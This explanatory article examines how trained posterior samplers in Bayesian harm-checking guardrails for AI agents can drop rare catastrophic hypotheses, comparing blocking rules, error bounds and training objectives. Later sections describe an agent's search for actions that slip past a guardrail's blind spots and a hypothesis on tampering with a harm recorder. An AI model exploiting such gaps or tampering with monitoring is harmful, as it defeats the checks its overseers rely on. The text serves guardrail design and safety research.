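# How learned posterior samplers miss rare catastrophic hypotheses, and how to find and correct the gap

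## What a posterior sampler does in a harm-checking guardrail

An AI guardrail is a program that checks each action another AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. One family of proposed guardrails estimates that risk using many possible explanations of how the world works, because explanations that fit the same observations can predict very different outcomes for an action. There are too many explanations to check one by one, so a neural network called a posterior sampler draws a manageable number at random, drawing more probable ones more often, and the guardrail uses these to estimate the risk. A typical weakness of posterior samplers is that they can almost entirely miss an improbable explanation that predicts disaster, in which case the guardrail may approve an action it should block.

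The idea comes from a research programme around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* set out the basic reasoning: an AI should not take an action if any plausible explanation of the data predicts that the action will cause major harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) worked out the mathematics and compared several rules for blocking actions. Some average the predicted harm over all explanations, while others use the most alarming plausible ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented the full proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model generates theories that account for the observations, and an inference machine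 uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. When the question is whether a proposed action would violate a safety rule, that probability can serve as a guardrail. According to the paper, researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

### Hypotheses and their probabilities

The guardrail starts with a body of data, D, such as sensor logs, experimental results, and records of what happened after earlier actions. A hypothesis (also called a "theory" in the literature) is a complete candidate explanation of D and gives a probability of harm for each possible action.

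Every hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h), its plausibility before the data. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down, so that simpler explanations start ahead. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability that h gives to the data that actually turned up. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

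$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

The denominator adds up prior times likelihood over every hypothesis h′ in the class, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

In the example used throughout, two hypotheses survive the data. Hypothesis K has posterior 0.01 and gives some action a harm probability of 0.9. Its rival has posterior 0.99 and gives the same action a harm probability of 0.0001. The guardrail's threshold, C, is 0.001, so the action passes with a tenfold margin if the rival is right, but its harm probability is 900 times the threshold if K is right. K need not be outlandish to have a posterior of 0.01. If both hypotheses fit the data equally well, Bengio's prior can produce this gap from a difference in description length of less than seven bits, which is less than one ordinary character of text.

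### Why a network does the sampling

Once someone has written down a hypothesis, they can usually compute its numerator in Bayes' rule by scoring its simplicity and how well it predicts the data. The denominator is harder to compute because it sums over every hypothesis in the class. For example, if the hypotheses are causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, there are 25 possible graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

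Sampling avoids computing the sum. If a program can draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities, the average over the draws approximates the posterior-weighted average over the entire class. The traditional method is a Markov chain, which holds one hypothesis at a time, makes a small random change to it, and keeps or discards the change by a rule that depends only on the ratio of the new hypothesis's numerator to the old one's. After enough steps, the chain visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

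A chain may need a very large number of steps. A posterior over a big space tends to have several modes, which are hypotheses, or clusters of similar hypotheses, that each hold a separate share of the probability. When the modes are tiny and far apart, a chain can take exponentially longer to sample all of them, or even to get from one to the next (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*). Suppose K differs from its rival by a dozen changes and every intermediate version explains the data badly. A chain that starts at the rival would have to accept a series of poor explanations to reach K, so it may stay at the rival for the whole run.

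A trained sampler builds each draw from scratch, so no draw depends on where the last one ended. Most of the computing happens once, during training, and each draw then takes a single pass through the construction. That suits a guardrail, which has to rule on an action while an agent waits. The network can also generalise from good hypotheses it has met to similar ones it has not. But this approach moves the difficulty into training. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) say in *GFlowNet Foundations* that training would be just as intractable as running the Markov chain if the modes had no shared structure from which the network could guess where new ones lie. A lone catastrophic hypothesis that resembles nothing else in the posterior comes close to that case.

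### A GFlowNet, one arrow at a time

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in steps. Training aims to make it produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score, the reward R. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, used one to sample causal graphs. Their network begins with a graph that has no arrows. At each step it either adds one arrow or stops, and a mask rules out any arrow that is already present or would close a loop. The reward of a graph G is its prior times its likelihood:

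$$R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$$

This is the numerator of Bayes' rule, so a network that samples in proportion to R samples from the posterior without computing the denominator.

The running example can be drawn as a graph with three variables: whether a valve is open, how high the pressure is in a tank, and whether the tank ruptures. The action is to open the valve, and the harm is a rupture. K is the graph with two arrows, valve → pressure and pressure → rupture. The rival has only the arrow valve → pressure, and in it, ruptures are rare accidents unrelated to pressure. Suppose every other graph explains the data so badly that its reward is practically zero, and scale the rewards so that the rival has 99 and K has 1.

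Two sets of probabilities describe the construction. The forward policy, $P_F(s' \mid s)$, is the probability that the network moves from a partial graph $s$ to the next one, $s'$. The backward policy, $P_B(s \mid s')$, gives a probability for each graph $s$ that could have come just before $s'$. The backward policy is necessary because the same graph can be built in many orders. A graph with $k$ arrows has $k!$ possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten arrows, and the reward has to be spread over all of them without double counting. Deleu and colleagues make every possible last arrow equally likely. K has two arrows and hence two orders, each with backward probability 1/2.

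Trajectory balance is the condition that ties these pieces together. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, state it for a path $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ that ends in the finished object $x = s_T$. Written out factor by factor, it is:

$$Z\,P_F(s_1 \mid s_0)\,P_F(s_2 \mid s_1) \cdots P_F(s_T \mid s_{T-1}) = R(x)\,P_B(s_{T-1} \mid s_T) \cdots P_B(s_1 \mid s_2)\,P_B(s_0 \mid s_1)$$

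Here $s_0$ is the empty starting point and T is the number of steps. Z is a single positive number, learned along with the policies, that estimates the sum of all rewards. The left side is Z times the probability that the network takes this path forwards. The right side is the reward at the end of the path times the probability of the same path backwards. With graphs, the decision to stop counts as one more forward step, and its backward counterpart has probability one. Training shrinks the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

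In the tank example, Z should be 99 + 1 = 100. Each of K's two routes must satisfy 100 × (forward probability) = 1 × 1/2, which gives 0.005 per route and 0.01 in total. The rival's single route has forward probability 0.99, and both totals match the posterior.

The word "flow" comes from picturing the same arithmetic as moving water. If 100 litres enter the empty graph, the forward policy sends 99.5 litres to the graph with the arrow valve → pressure and half a litre to the one with the arrow pressure → rupture. At valve → pressure, 99 litres stop, because that graph is the rival, and half a litre flows on to K. The half litre at pressure → rupture also flows to K. The sampler therefore reaches K only through two branches, each carrying about half a percent of the water.

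If trajectory balance holds on every path, the sampler reproduces the posterior exactly. But as Younis and colleagues point out, training enforces this condition only on the paths it visits. This hardly matters in a three-variable graph, where training can visit every path, but in a graph with dozens of variables, K may be many arrows away from any graph the network has built before.

### Variational samplers

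A variational sampler approximates the same posterior more directly. The engineer chooses a family of distributions that are easy to draw from, commonly a normalising flow, which is a network that transforms simple random noise into samples from a more complicated distribution while keeping track of each sample's probability. Training then adjusts the network to minimise a divergence between its distribution q and the posterior p, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Like a GFlowNet, the method needs only prior times likelihood and no draws from the true posterior. The two approaches are closely related, and the Scientist AI proposal of Bengio and colleagues groups them together. The GFlowNet has a practical advantage when the hypotheses are causal graphs. Deleu and colleagues observe that some variational methods discourage loops only through a soft prior, so they can produce graphs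 that are not valid hypotheses.

### Mode dropping

A sampler drops a mode when it gives the mode so much less probability than the posterior does that it almost never draws it. The probability is seldom exactly zero, because a GFlowNet typically picks each step with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and gives every permitted option a probability above zero. Younis and colleagues therefore define an object as reachable if the sampler has at least some small probability ε of producing it within a set number of steps. Seeing an object with a lower probability takes on the order of 1/ε draws or more, and the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of improbable steps needed to produce the object.

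A learned sampler can give a region it misses a very small probability. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) reports an experiment on a 31 by 31 grid in which the reward lay on rings. Three GFlowNets were trained independently with trajectory balance, and the experiment was repeated with two more random seeds. Every network settled on the same easy inner ring. The final probabilities, calculated exactly rather than estimated by sampling, were below 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the distant ring. A coordinated method trained on the same number of paths gave that ring a probability of 0.77. At 10⁻¹⁰, a user would need about ten billion draws to expect a single visit.

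Variational samplers fail in the same manner. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, trained normalising flows on a target with eight separate clusters and obtained flows that covered only two of them. Xu measures the damage as missing mass, the total probability that the sampler under-represents:

$$M = \sum_j \max(p_j - q_j,\ 0)$$

The sum runs over the modes, where $p_j$ is mode j's share of the target and $q_j$ is its share of the sampler's draws. It counts both modes that the sampler never enters and modes that it enters too rarely. Xu's flows were missing 78 to 87 percent of the mass. A sampler that lost K would be missing only one percent, so it would score very well by this measure despite having lost the only hypothesis that gives a reason to stop the action. These two experiments did not test such small modes, but a small mode is presumably no easier to find than a large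 one.

Bengio worries most about missing modes, because they lead to confident and wrong predictions that an action is safe. He considers two other faults milder. A sampler may have the right hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities, but further tuning can correct these, and error estimates can allow for what remains. It may also include spurious modes, which are hypotheses that the data do not support. Bengio says these mostly make the system too cautious. That is true if the guardrail reacts to any plausible warning, but if it averages the harm across hypotheses, a spurious hypothesis that predicts no danger would weaken the warning from a correct one.

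### Other reasons for an absent hypothesis

K can also be absent from the guardrail's draws when the sampler has dropped nothing.

The missing hypothesis may never have been in the hypothesis class. If heat makes tanks rupture but no variable in the graph represents heat, no arrangement of arrows can express the true explanation, and even perfect sampling would not help. Bengio and colleagues exclude this problem from their safety bounds by assuming that the true theory is in the class and has a prior above zero. Fixing it requires a richer language for hypotheses.

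Alternatively, K is in the class but the prior or the data have made it negligible. If K needed twenty more bits to describe than its rival and fit the data equally well, its posterior would be about one in a million. A faithful sampler would then be right to almost never draw it. Anyone who still thinks K deserves attention disagrees with the prior or the evidence, and retraining the network will not resolve that disagreement.

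A correct sampler can also miss K by chance. It draws K with probability 0.01, so a batch of 100 draws contains no K 37 percent of the time, and it takes 459 draws to bring that chance below one percent. Drawing more samples fixes this but barely helps with mode dropping. If training has pushed the probability of K down to 10⁻¹⁰, a batch of a million draws will still miss it 99.99 percent of the time.

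In all these cases, the guardrail gets the same evidence, a batch of draws that resemble the rival and put the probability of harm near 0.0001. Someone who already had K in mind could distinguish mode dropping from the other cases by computing K's reward, finding that it is 1/99 of the rival's, and comparing that ratio with the ratio of the sampler's own probabilities for the two. The sampler's own draws will not reveal the missing mode, but Bengio notes that once it is found, training can measure the error and correct it.

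## How much a missing hypothesis can change the guardrail's decision

A missing hypothesis matters only if it changes what the guardrail allows, which depends on the rule that combines the hypotheses' predictions of harm into one decision. Bengio and colleagues compared three such rules in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* If the guardrail averages over hypotheses, losing one shifts its estimate of harm by no more than that hypothesis's share of the posterior. If the guardrail uses the worst plausible prediction, it protects better when no hypothesis is missing, but losing one improbable hypothesis can take its estimate from near-certain disaster to almost no risk.

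### Three rules for blocking an action

Let $f_h(a)$ be the probability of harm that hypothesis h gives to action a. The average-harm rule weights each prediction by the posterior of its hypothesis and rejects the action if the total exceeds the threshold C:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid D)\, f_h(a) > C$$

This total is the best estimate of the risk given the guardrail's posterior over hypotheses, but it may be far from the risk under the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the correct member is in the minority, the committee can vote for the wrong decision.

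The cautious-hypothesis rule picks out one hypothesis that is both plausible and alarming, and trusts its prediction:

$$\tilde h = \arg\max_h\, P(h \mid D)\, f_h(a), \qquad \text{reject if } f_{\tilde h}(a) > C$$

The guardrail uses the product of posterior and harm only to select the hypothesis. It then compares that hypothesis's harm prediction, unweighted by the posterior, with C.

Proposition 3.3 of the paper guarantees that, after enough data, the harm predicted by this rule's choice, $\tilde h$, is at least the harm predicted by the true hypothesis, h*. The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that there are countably many hypotheses, all making different predictions, and that h* has a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, h* eventually has the highest posterior. Since $\tilde h$ has a posterior no larger than that of h*,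 but a product of posterior and predicted harm at least as large, its predicted harm must be at least as large.

The proposition does not specify how much data is enough, and with less than that the rule can fail even if the posterior is perfect. Suppose the true hypothesis has posterior 0.01 and predicts a 0.9 probability of harm, while a rival has posterior 0.99 and predicts 0.02. The rule selects the rival because its posterior times its harm probability is larger (0.0198 versus 0.009). With the threshold C at 0.05, the guardrail then accepts an action that is 90 percent likely to cause harm.

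The credible-set rule checks every hypothesis above a certain level of plausibility. It ranks the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the total posterior down to and including itself:

$$I^\alpha = \Big\{h_n : P(h_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(h_m \mid D)\Big\}, \qquad \text{reject if } \max_{h \in I^\alpha} f_h(a) > C$$

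A smaller α admits more hypotheses to the set and makes the guardrail more cautious. Proposition 4.5 states that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis in the set is at least the true probability. This holds for all times and actions simultaneously. The observations need not be independent, so the result covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

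The argument bounds how far unlucky data can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis h*. Data generated by h* can temporarily favour a rival, but 1/P(h* | D) never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result, the posterior of h* therefore has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that product, h* stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues also show that this limit cannot be improved in general. In their example, a particular first observation has probability δ under the true hypothesis and probability one under the rival, and the two hypotheses agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to roughly δ times its prior and never recovers.

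The forum essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises both guarantees for assuming that the true hypothesis is in the class and has a prior above zero. It argues that if this assumption fails, no weaker guarantee takes their place, and that checking the assumption for an AI that acts in the open world would amount to checking that its whole model of the world is adequate. Bengio and colleagues give an example of how badly inference can behave when the assumption fails. A coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with a prior above zero are two equal and opposite biases. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other.

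Mode dropping creates the same problem even when the guardrail's hypothesis class is adequate. If the sampler never draws the true hypothesis, the guardrail acts as though that hypothesis had a prior of zero, and the theorem no longer applies to its decisions.

### The tank example under each rule

With K present, the average in the running example is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0091. The first product is 0.009 for K and the second is 0.000099 for the rival, so the cautious-hypothesis rule selects K and uses its prediction of 0.9. The credible-set rule also gives 0.9 if α is at most 0.01. The table uses α = 0.005 and shows the results when the sampler drops K and gives its probability to the rival.

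| Rule | Harm estimate with K | Harm estimate without K | Decision at C = 0.001 | Decision at C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-harm | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | reject, then accept | accept both times |
| Cautious-hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.0001 | reject, then accept | reject, then accept |
| Credible-set | 0.9 | 0.0001 | reject, then accept | reject, then accept |

At the stricter threshold, losing K changes all three rules from blocking the action to allowing it. At C = 0.05, the average-harm rule allows the action with or without K. If K is true, the tank is then 90 percent likely to rupture. The engineer already accepted a one percent chance that K is true by choosing this rule and threshold.

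The rules differ in how much the sampler must understate K before the decision changes. At C = 0.001, the average-harm rule still rejects the action as long as K's share is at least about 0.001, a tenth of the correct figure. The cautious-hypothesis rule rejects it until K's share falls to about 0.00011, roughly a ninetieth of the correct figure. The credible-set rule rejects it until the share falls below α. All three rules can therefore tolerate some error in the probability of a hypothesis that the sampler finds, but not a share of 10⁻¹⁰, the order of magnitude that the grid experiment in the previous section found for a dropped mode.

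### How far each estimate can be wrong

The average-harm rule has a general limit on its error. Let $p_h$ be the true posterior of hypothesis h, and let $q_h$ be the sampler's probability of drawing it. The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(p, q), is the missing mass from the previous section, counted over single hypotheses instead of modes. Because p and q both sum to one, the sampler must give exactly the same amount in excess to other hypotheses. The greatest possible error arises when every understated hypothesis predicts certain harm and every overstated one predicts none, or the reverse. Hence:

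$$\Big|\sum_h p_h f_h(a) - \sum_h q_h f_h(a)\Big| \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

If a sampler drops a hypothesis with posterior ε and is otherwise correct, the distance is ε, so the average moves by at most ε. In the tank example, it moves by 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.0001), or about 0.009, which is close to the limit of 0.01.

An engineer who knew that the missing mass was at most 0.01 could therefore make the average-harm rule safe again by lowering the threshold C from 0.05 to 0.04. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also sets its guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. But this correction fails when C is 0.001, because subtracting 0.01 leaves a negative threshold and the guardrail would reject everything. For the average-harm rule, the missing mass has to be smaller than the risk the engineer will accept. Catastrophic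 harms call for very low thresholds, so the sampler can miss only a very small amount of mass.

The other two rules have no such limit. Suppose that K has posterior ε and predicts certain harm, while a rival hypothesis has the rest of the posterior and predicts no harm. The cautious-hypothesis rule estimates the harm at 1 if K is present and at 0 if it is missing, whether ε is one in ten or one in a billion. The credible-set rule's estimate changes by the same amount whenever ε is at least α. Knowing that a sampler has captured 99.99 percent of the posterior therefore gives almost no assurance about either rule, since the missing 0.01 percent may contain the hypothesis that would have changed the guardrail's decision.

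Both rules are so sensitive because they discard the posterior weight once a hypothesis has qualified. A rule that kept the weight would be less sensitive to a missing hypothesis, but much less useful. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker bound of this kind, in which the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. If δ = 0.05 and the true hypothesis was one of 1,024 with equal priors, the bound is about 184 with K present and about 2 without it. Since no probability exceeds one, neither bound rules anything out, and a guardrail that relied on them would block the action regardless of what the sampler had found.

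### How fine the coverage has to be

The condition on α determines how improbable a hypothesis the sampler must still be able to find. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the prior instead halves with each extra bit of description, the upper limit on α halves too. A true hypothesis that takes 30 bits to write down, fewer than four characters of ordinary text, has a prior of about one in a billion, so α has to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The engineer also has to choose α without knowing which hypothesis is true or how long its description is.

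These figures are worst cases. Data usually raise the posterior of the true hypothesis well above its prior, which makes it easier for a sampler to find. But some hypotheses remain in the minority however much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues describe two hypotheses that agree on every ordinary observation. Under the first, harm means that harm has occurred, and under the second, that the monitoring system has recorded harm. As long as the recorder works, no observation favours either, and the ratio of their posteriors stays at the ratio of their priors. Their predictions differ for an action that tampers with the recorder. If the first hypothesis treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt when its credible set contains both hypotheses. If the sampler has dropped the first hypothesis, the guardrail would let the attempt through, and none of the earlier data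 could have shown that the hypothesis was missing.

Even a perfect sampler needs many draws to find a rare hypothesis. The chance that n independent draws all miss a hypothesis with posterior ε is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of draws needed to see the hypothesis at least once with 95 percent probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

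The number of draws needed is 299 for K, which has posterior 0.01; about 61,000 for a hypothesis right at the limit in the 1,024-hypothesis case; and about 64 billion for the 30-bit hypothesis. A guardrail that has to decide on an action while an agent waits could perhaps make 299 draws in time.

Once the sampler has drawn K, the cautious-hypothesis and credible-set rules need no further draws of it, provided that the guardrail can compute each hypothesis's reward, which is its prior times its likelihood. In the tank example, K has a reward of 1 and its rival has 99. The cautious-hypothesis rule compares 1 × 0.9 with 99 × 0.0001 and selects K. It can use rewards in place of posterior probabilities because the unknown denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both hypotheses. The credible-set rule needs K's share of the total reward of all hypotheses ranked at or above it, which is 1/(99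 + 1), or 0.01. If the sampler has missed hypotheses more probable than K, this calculation overstates K's share, which makes the guardrail more cautious. The average-harm rule can also use rewards instead of counting how often each hypothesis is drawn, but its result is reliable only if the hypotheses found so far hold nearly all the posterior probability.

This changes the task from sampling to searching, and a search can target alarming hypotheses. Bengio suggests drawing from the posterior that would apply if the action were known to cause harm, which is proportional to P(h | D) times $f_h(a)$. In the tank example, K holds 98.9 percent of that distribution, so an exact sampler would nearly always find it on the first draw. But Bengio points out that the same network would supply both distributions, so a mode missing from one would be missing from the other. Bengio and colleagues consider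 the credible set much harder to approximate than the posterior.

### An experiment with an exact posterior

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a game they call the exploding bandit, where the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms. Each arm has a visible code of ten binary digits, and a hidden code of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both codes have a one, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward of the best arm in a typical game.

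Each of the 1,024 possible hidden codes is a hypothesis, and all start out equally likely. After every payout, the agent updates its posterior and chooses again, favouring arms with a higher expected reward. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The guardrail removes any arm it rejects, and the episode ends if it rejects all ten. Besides the three rules, the experiment included a "cheating" guardrail that had access to the hidden code and therefore to the true probability of an explosion. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at several values of C.

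Under the average-harm rule, the agent never died at low thresholds, but at higher ones it died often and generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail. The credible-set rule's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the rule included little beyond the most probable codes and rarely rejected an arm, so deaths were frequent. Rejecting fewer arms also increased the reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every arm, and both deaths and rewards were low. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of the average-harm rule, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious-hypothesis rule was about as conservative as the credible-set rule with a low α, although the game violates its assumptions because the agent's choices make the observations dependent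 and different codes can produce identical predictions.

A second test measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The agent chose arms at random, without rejections or deaths, over another 10,000 episodes. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is 95 percent at α ≈ 0.00005, but it gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger α, the actual frequency was well above this minimum. But when Bengio and colleagues looked only at arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms, where overestimating was easy and did little for safety. Evaluations based on how often a guardrail's estimates are high enough should therefore report dangerous actions separately.

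The experiment does not test mode dropping, because a computer can score all 1,024 codes and calculate the posterior exactly. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its experiments as toy settings for this reason. A co-author who presented the paper on an AI safety forum expected readers to reply that obtaining such an accurate posterior was the hard part, and he agreed. The results for large α are the closest to relevant evidence. Raising α removes improbable hypotheses, much as a poor sampler would, and deaths increased. But α removes only hypotheses with a low posterior, whereas a trained sampler can miss a hypothesis however high its posterior.

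The paper lists six problems that stand between these rules and a working guardrail:

- Overcaution: some simple hypotheses may go on predicting harm from harmless actions, however much data arrives. A human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.
- Estimating the posterior, for which Bengio and colleagues propose trained samplers.
- Finding a cautious hypothesis quickly enough to judge an action as it comes up.
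- Working with partial explanations, because a complete theory of the data may be too large to handle. People do something similar when they imagine how a plan could go wrong.
- Turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something that has a probability.
- Correcting for errors in the learned estimates, including loopholes that an agent might learn to exploit.

Mode dropping links the second problem to the last. The trained sampler that makes it practical to sample from the posterior also introduces errors, and an agent's choice of actions can make those errors much more harmful.

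### When an agent selects actions that pass

The calculations so far take the proposed action as given. But an agent proposes actions that serve its goals, and it may try another when the guardrail rejects the first. The actions that get through then include more that the guardrail should have rejected than a random selection would.

Even ordinary noise has this effect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better on a small test. They consider a harmful change whose true effect is one standard deviation of the test's noise below zero. The error averages zero over all tests, but the change passes only when the error favours it by more than one standard deviation. This happens about 16 percent of the time, and the error then averages 1.53 standard deviations. The same arithmetic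 applies to a noisy estimate of harm. If an action's true risk is one standard deviation above the threshold, the guardrail allows it only when the estimate is more than one standard deviation too low.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. A language model attempted problems until an automatic checker accepted an answer, and human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted answers. They found that 28 percent were wrong where two attempts were enough, 35 percent where it took three or four, and 49 percent where it took five to eight. When a model rarely solves a problem, correct answers are scarce, so the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers it accepts. By the same reasoning, an action that passes after a series of rejections deserves more suspicion than one that passes the first time.

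A dropped hypothesis can do far more damage when the agent chooses actions by payoff than when it chooses at random. Imagine 1,000 possible actions, ten of them dangerous. The sampler's hypotheses identify nine of the ten, and only the dropped hypothesis, K, identifies the last. If the agent picks at random among the 991 actions that the guardrail allows, it chooses the dangerous one about 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose the ten dangerous actions also have the ten highest expected payoffs, as in the exploding bandit, and the agent tries actions in order from the highest payoff down. The guardrail blocks nine of the dangerous actions, so the agent is certain to take the remaining one, even if it doesn't know about the guardrail or intend to deceive it.

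Collecting more draws barely helps with a dropped hypothesis, though it does reduce ordinary noise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, for example, the final score overstated the system's true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 items, but by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

The exact credible-set bound holds for all actions at once, so an agent can search as long as it likes without finding an action whose true risk exceeds the guardrail's estimate, except in the cases covered by δ. Dropping the true hypothesis removes this protection where a determined search would be most likely to find the gap. *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' announcement of a talk by Bengio, raises the possibility that the optimisation used to fit the posterior could also create loopholes biased towards underestimating harm.

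Selection also makes a guardrail's error rate hard to measure in advance. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, tests on a fixed set of actions don't necessarily show how the guardrail will perform in use. Records of the agent working without a guardrail have the same limitation, because they don't show how the agent responds to being blocked. A guardrail that misses one dangerous action in 1,000 on old logs may miss far more when the agent responds to a block by looking for actions the guardrail will allow.

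### When decisions repeat

A small risk per action adds up over a long series. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the standard formula to estimate the chance that at least one of n queries to a language model produces a dangerous output:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for query i. Because risk accumulates over actions, the agent in the exploding bandit often died at C = 0.1 even under the guardrail that knew the true risks. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, has a 93 percent chance of dying. With C = 0.001, taking 1,000 actions at the threshold carries a 63 percent chance of harm. The credible-set theorem does not remove this risk, because it bounds the harm probability of each action separately, even though its confidence level covers the entire series.

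The formula treats the risks as independent, but risks that depend on the same hypothesis are not. K is either true for every opening of the valve or true for none. Suppose that K gave each opening a harm probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9. For a single opening, K would add 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the average, bringing it to about 0.0006. The average-harm rule would then allow the action at C = 0.001, even with a perfect sampler. But over 100 openings, the probability of at least one rupture under K is 99.4 percent, and K's contribution to the average rises to 0.0099.

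Dropping K still cannot change the average estimate for the whole series by more than the total variation limit of 0.01, but repetition has raised the error from a twentieth of that limit to almost all of it. If K is true, the risk of harm has risen from one in twenty to a near-certainty. An engineer can catch part of the accumulated risk by judging the 100 openings as a single plan, for which the average harm is about 0.02 with K and 0.01 without it. Checking the openings one at a time gives no extra chance of detecting the danger, because every check uses the same trained sampler, which omits K.

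## How training objectives penalise a dropped hypothesis

Under the most common training objectives, dropping a hypothesis with posterior probability ε raises the loss by only about ε, however much harm the hypothesis predicts, so training barely penalises a sampler for dropping a rare catastrophic hypothesis. Some alternative objectives penalise the omission more heavily, but only when training encounters the hypothesis, which rarely happens once the sampler has dropped it.

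### What it costs to lose K

Most objectives for posterior samplers come from one of two KL divergences between the sampler's distribution q and the posterior p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_h q_h\ln\frac{q_h}{p_h},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_h p_h\ln\frac{p_h}{q_h}$$

The first is the reverse KL, which averages over the sampler's draws, and the second is the forward KL, which averages over draws from the posterior. Both are zero only if the two distributions are identical, and both are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

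Suppose the sampler never draws K but is otherwise correct, with K's probability ε shared among the other hypotheses in proportion to their own probabilities. The ratio q/p is then 1/(1 − ε) for every hypothesis it draws, and the reverse KL is −ln(1 − ε). That is about 0.01 nats for ε = 0.01 and 0.0001 nats for ε = 0.0001. K adds nothing to the sum because its weight is zero, so the whole penalty comes from slightly overstating the probabilities of the other hypotheses.

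The table shows both divergences in the tank example as the sampler draws K less and less often.

| K's share of the draws | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0101 | 0.174 |
| 0 | 0.0101 | infinite |

The reverse KL is already close to its upper limit when the sampler draws K a hundred times too rarely. The forward KL has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the sampler understates K, so the sampler's probability for K would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴⁶ before the penalty reached one nat. The forward KL penalty also shrinks with ε. For a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.0001, a hundredfold understatement adds only 0.00036 nats. Any penalty weighted by ε will be small for a rare hypothesis, and a slight misfit elsewhere can outweigh it.

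*Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes zero-forcing from zero-avoiding objectives. A zero-forcing objective, such as the reverse KL, makes the best available sampler give zero probability wherever the target does. A zero-avoiding objective, such as the forward KL, makes it give nonzero probability wherever the target does. Zero-avoidance guarantees very little for a guardrail, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ satisfies the definition.

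Engineers nevertheless tend to use the reverse KL, because the forward KL requires draws from the posterior, which are exactly what they lack. The reverse KL needs only the sampler's own draws and the reward R:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_h q_h\,(\ln q_h-\ln R_h)+\ln Z$$

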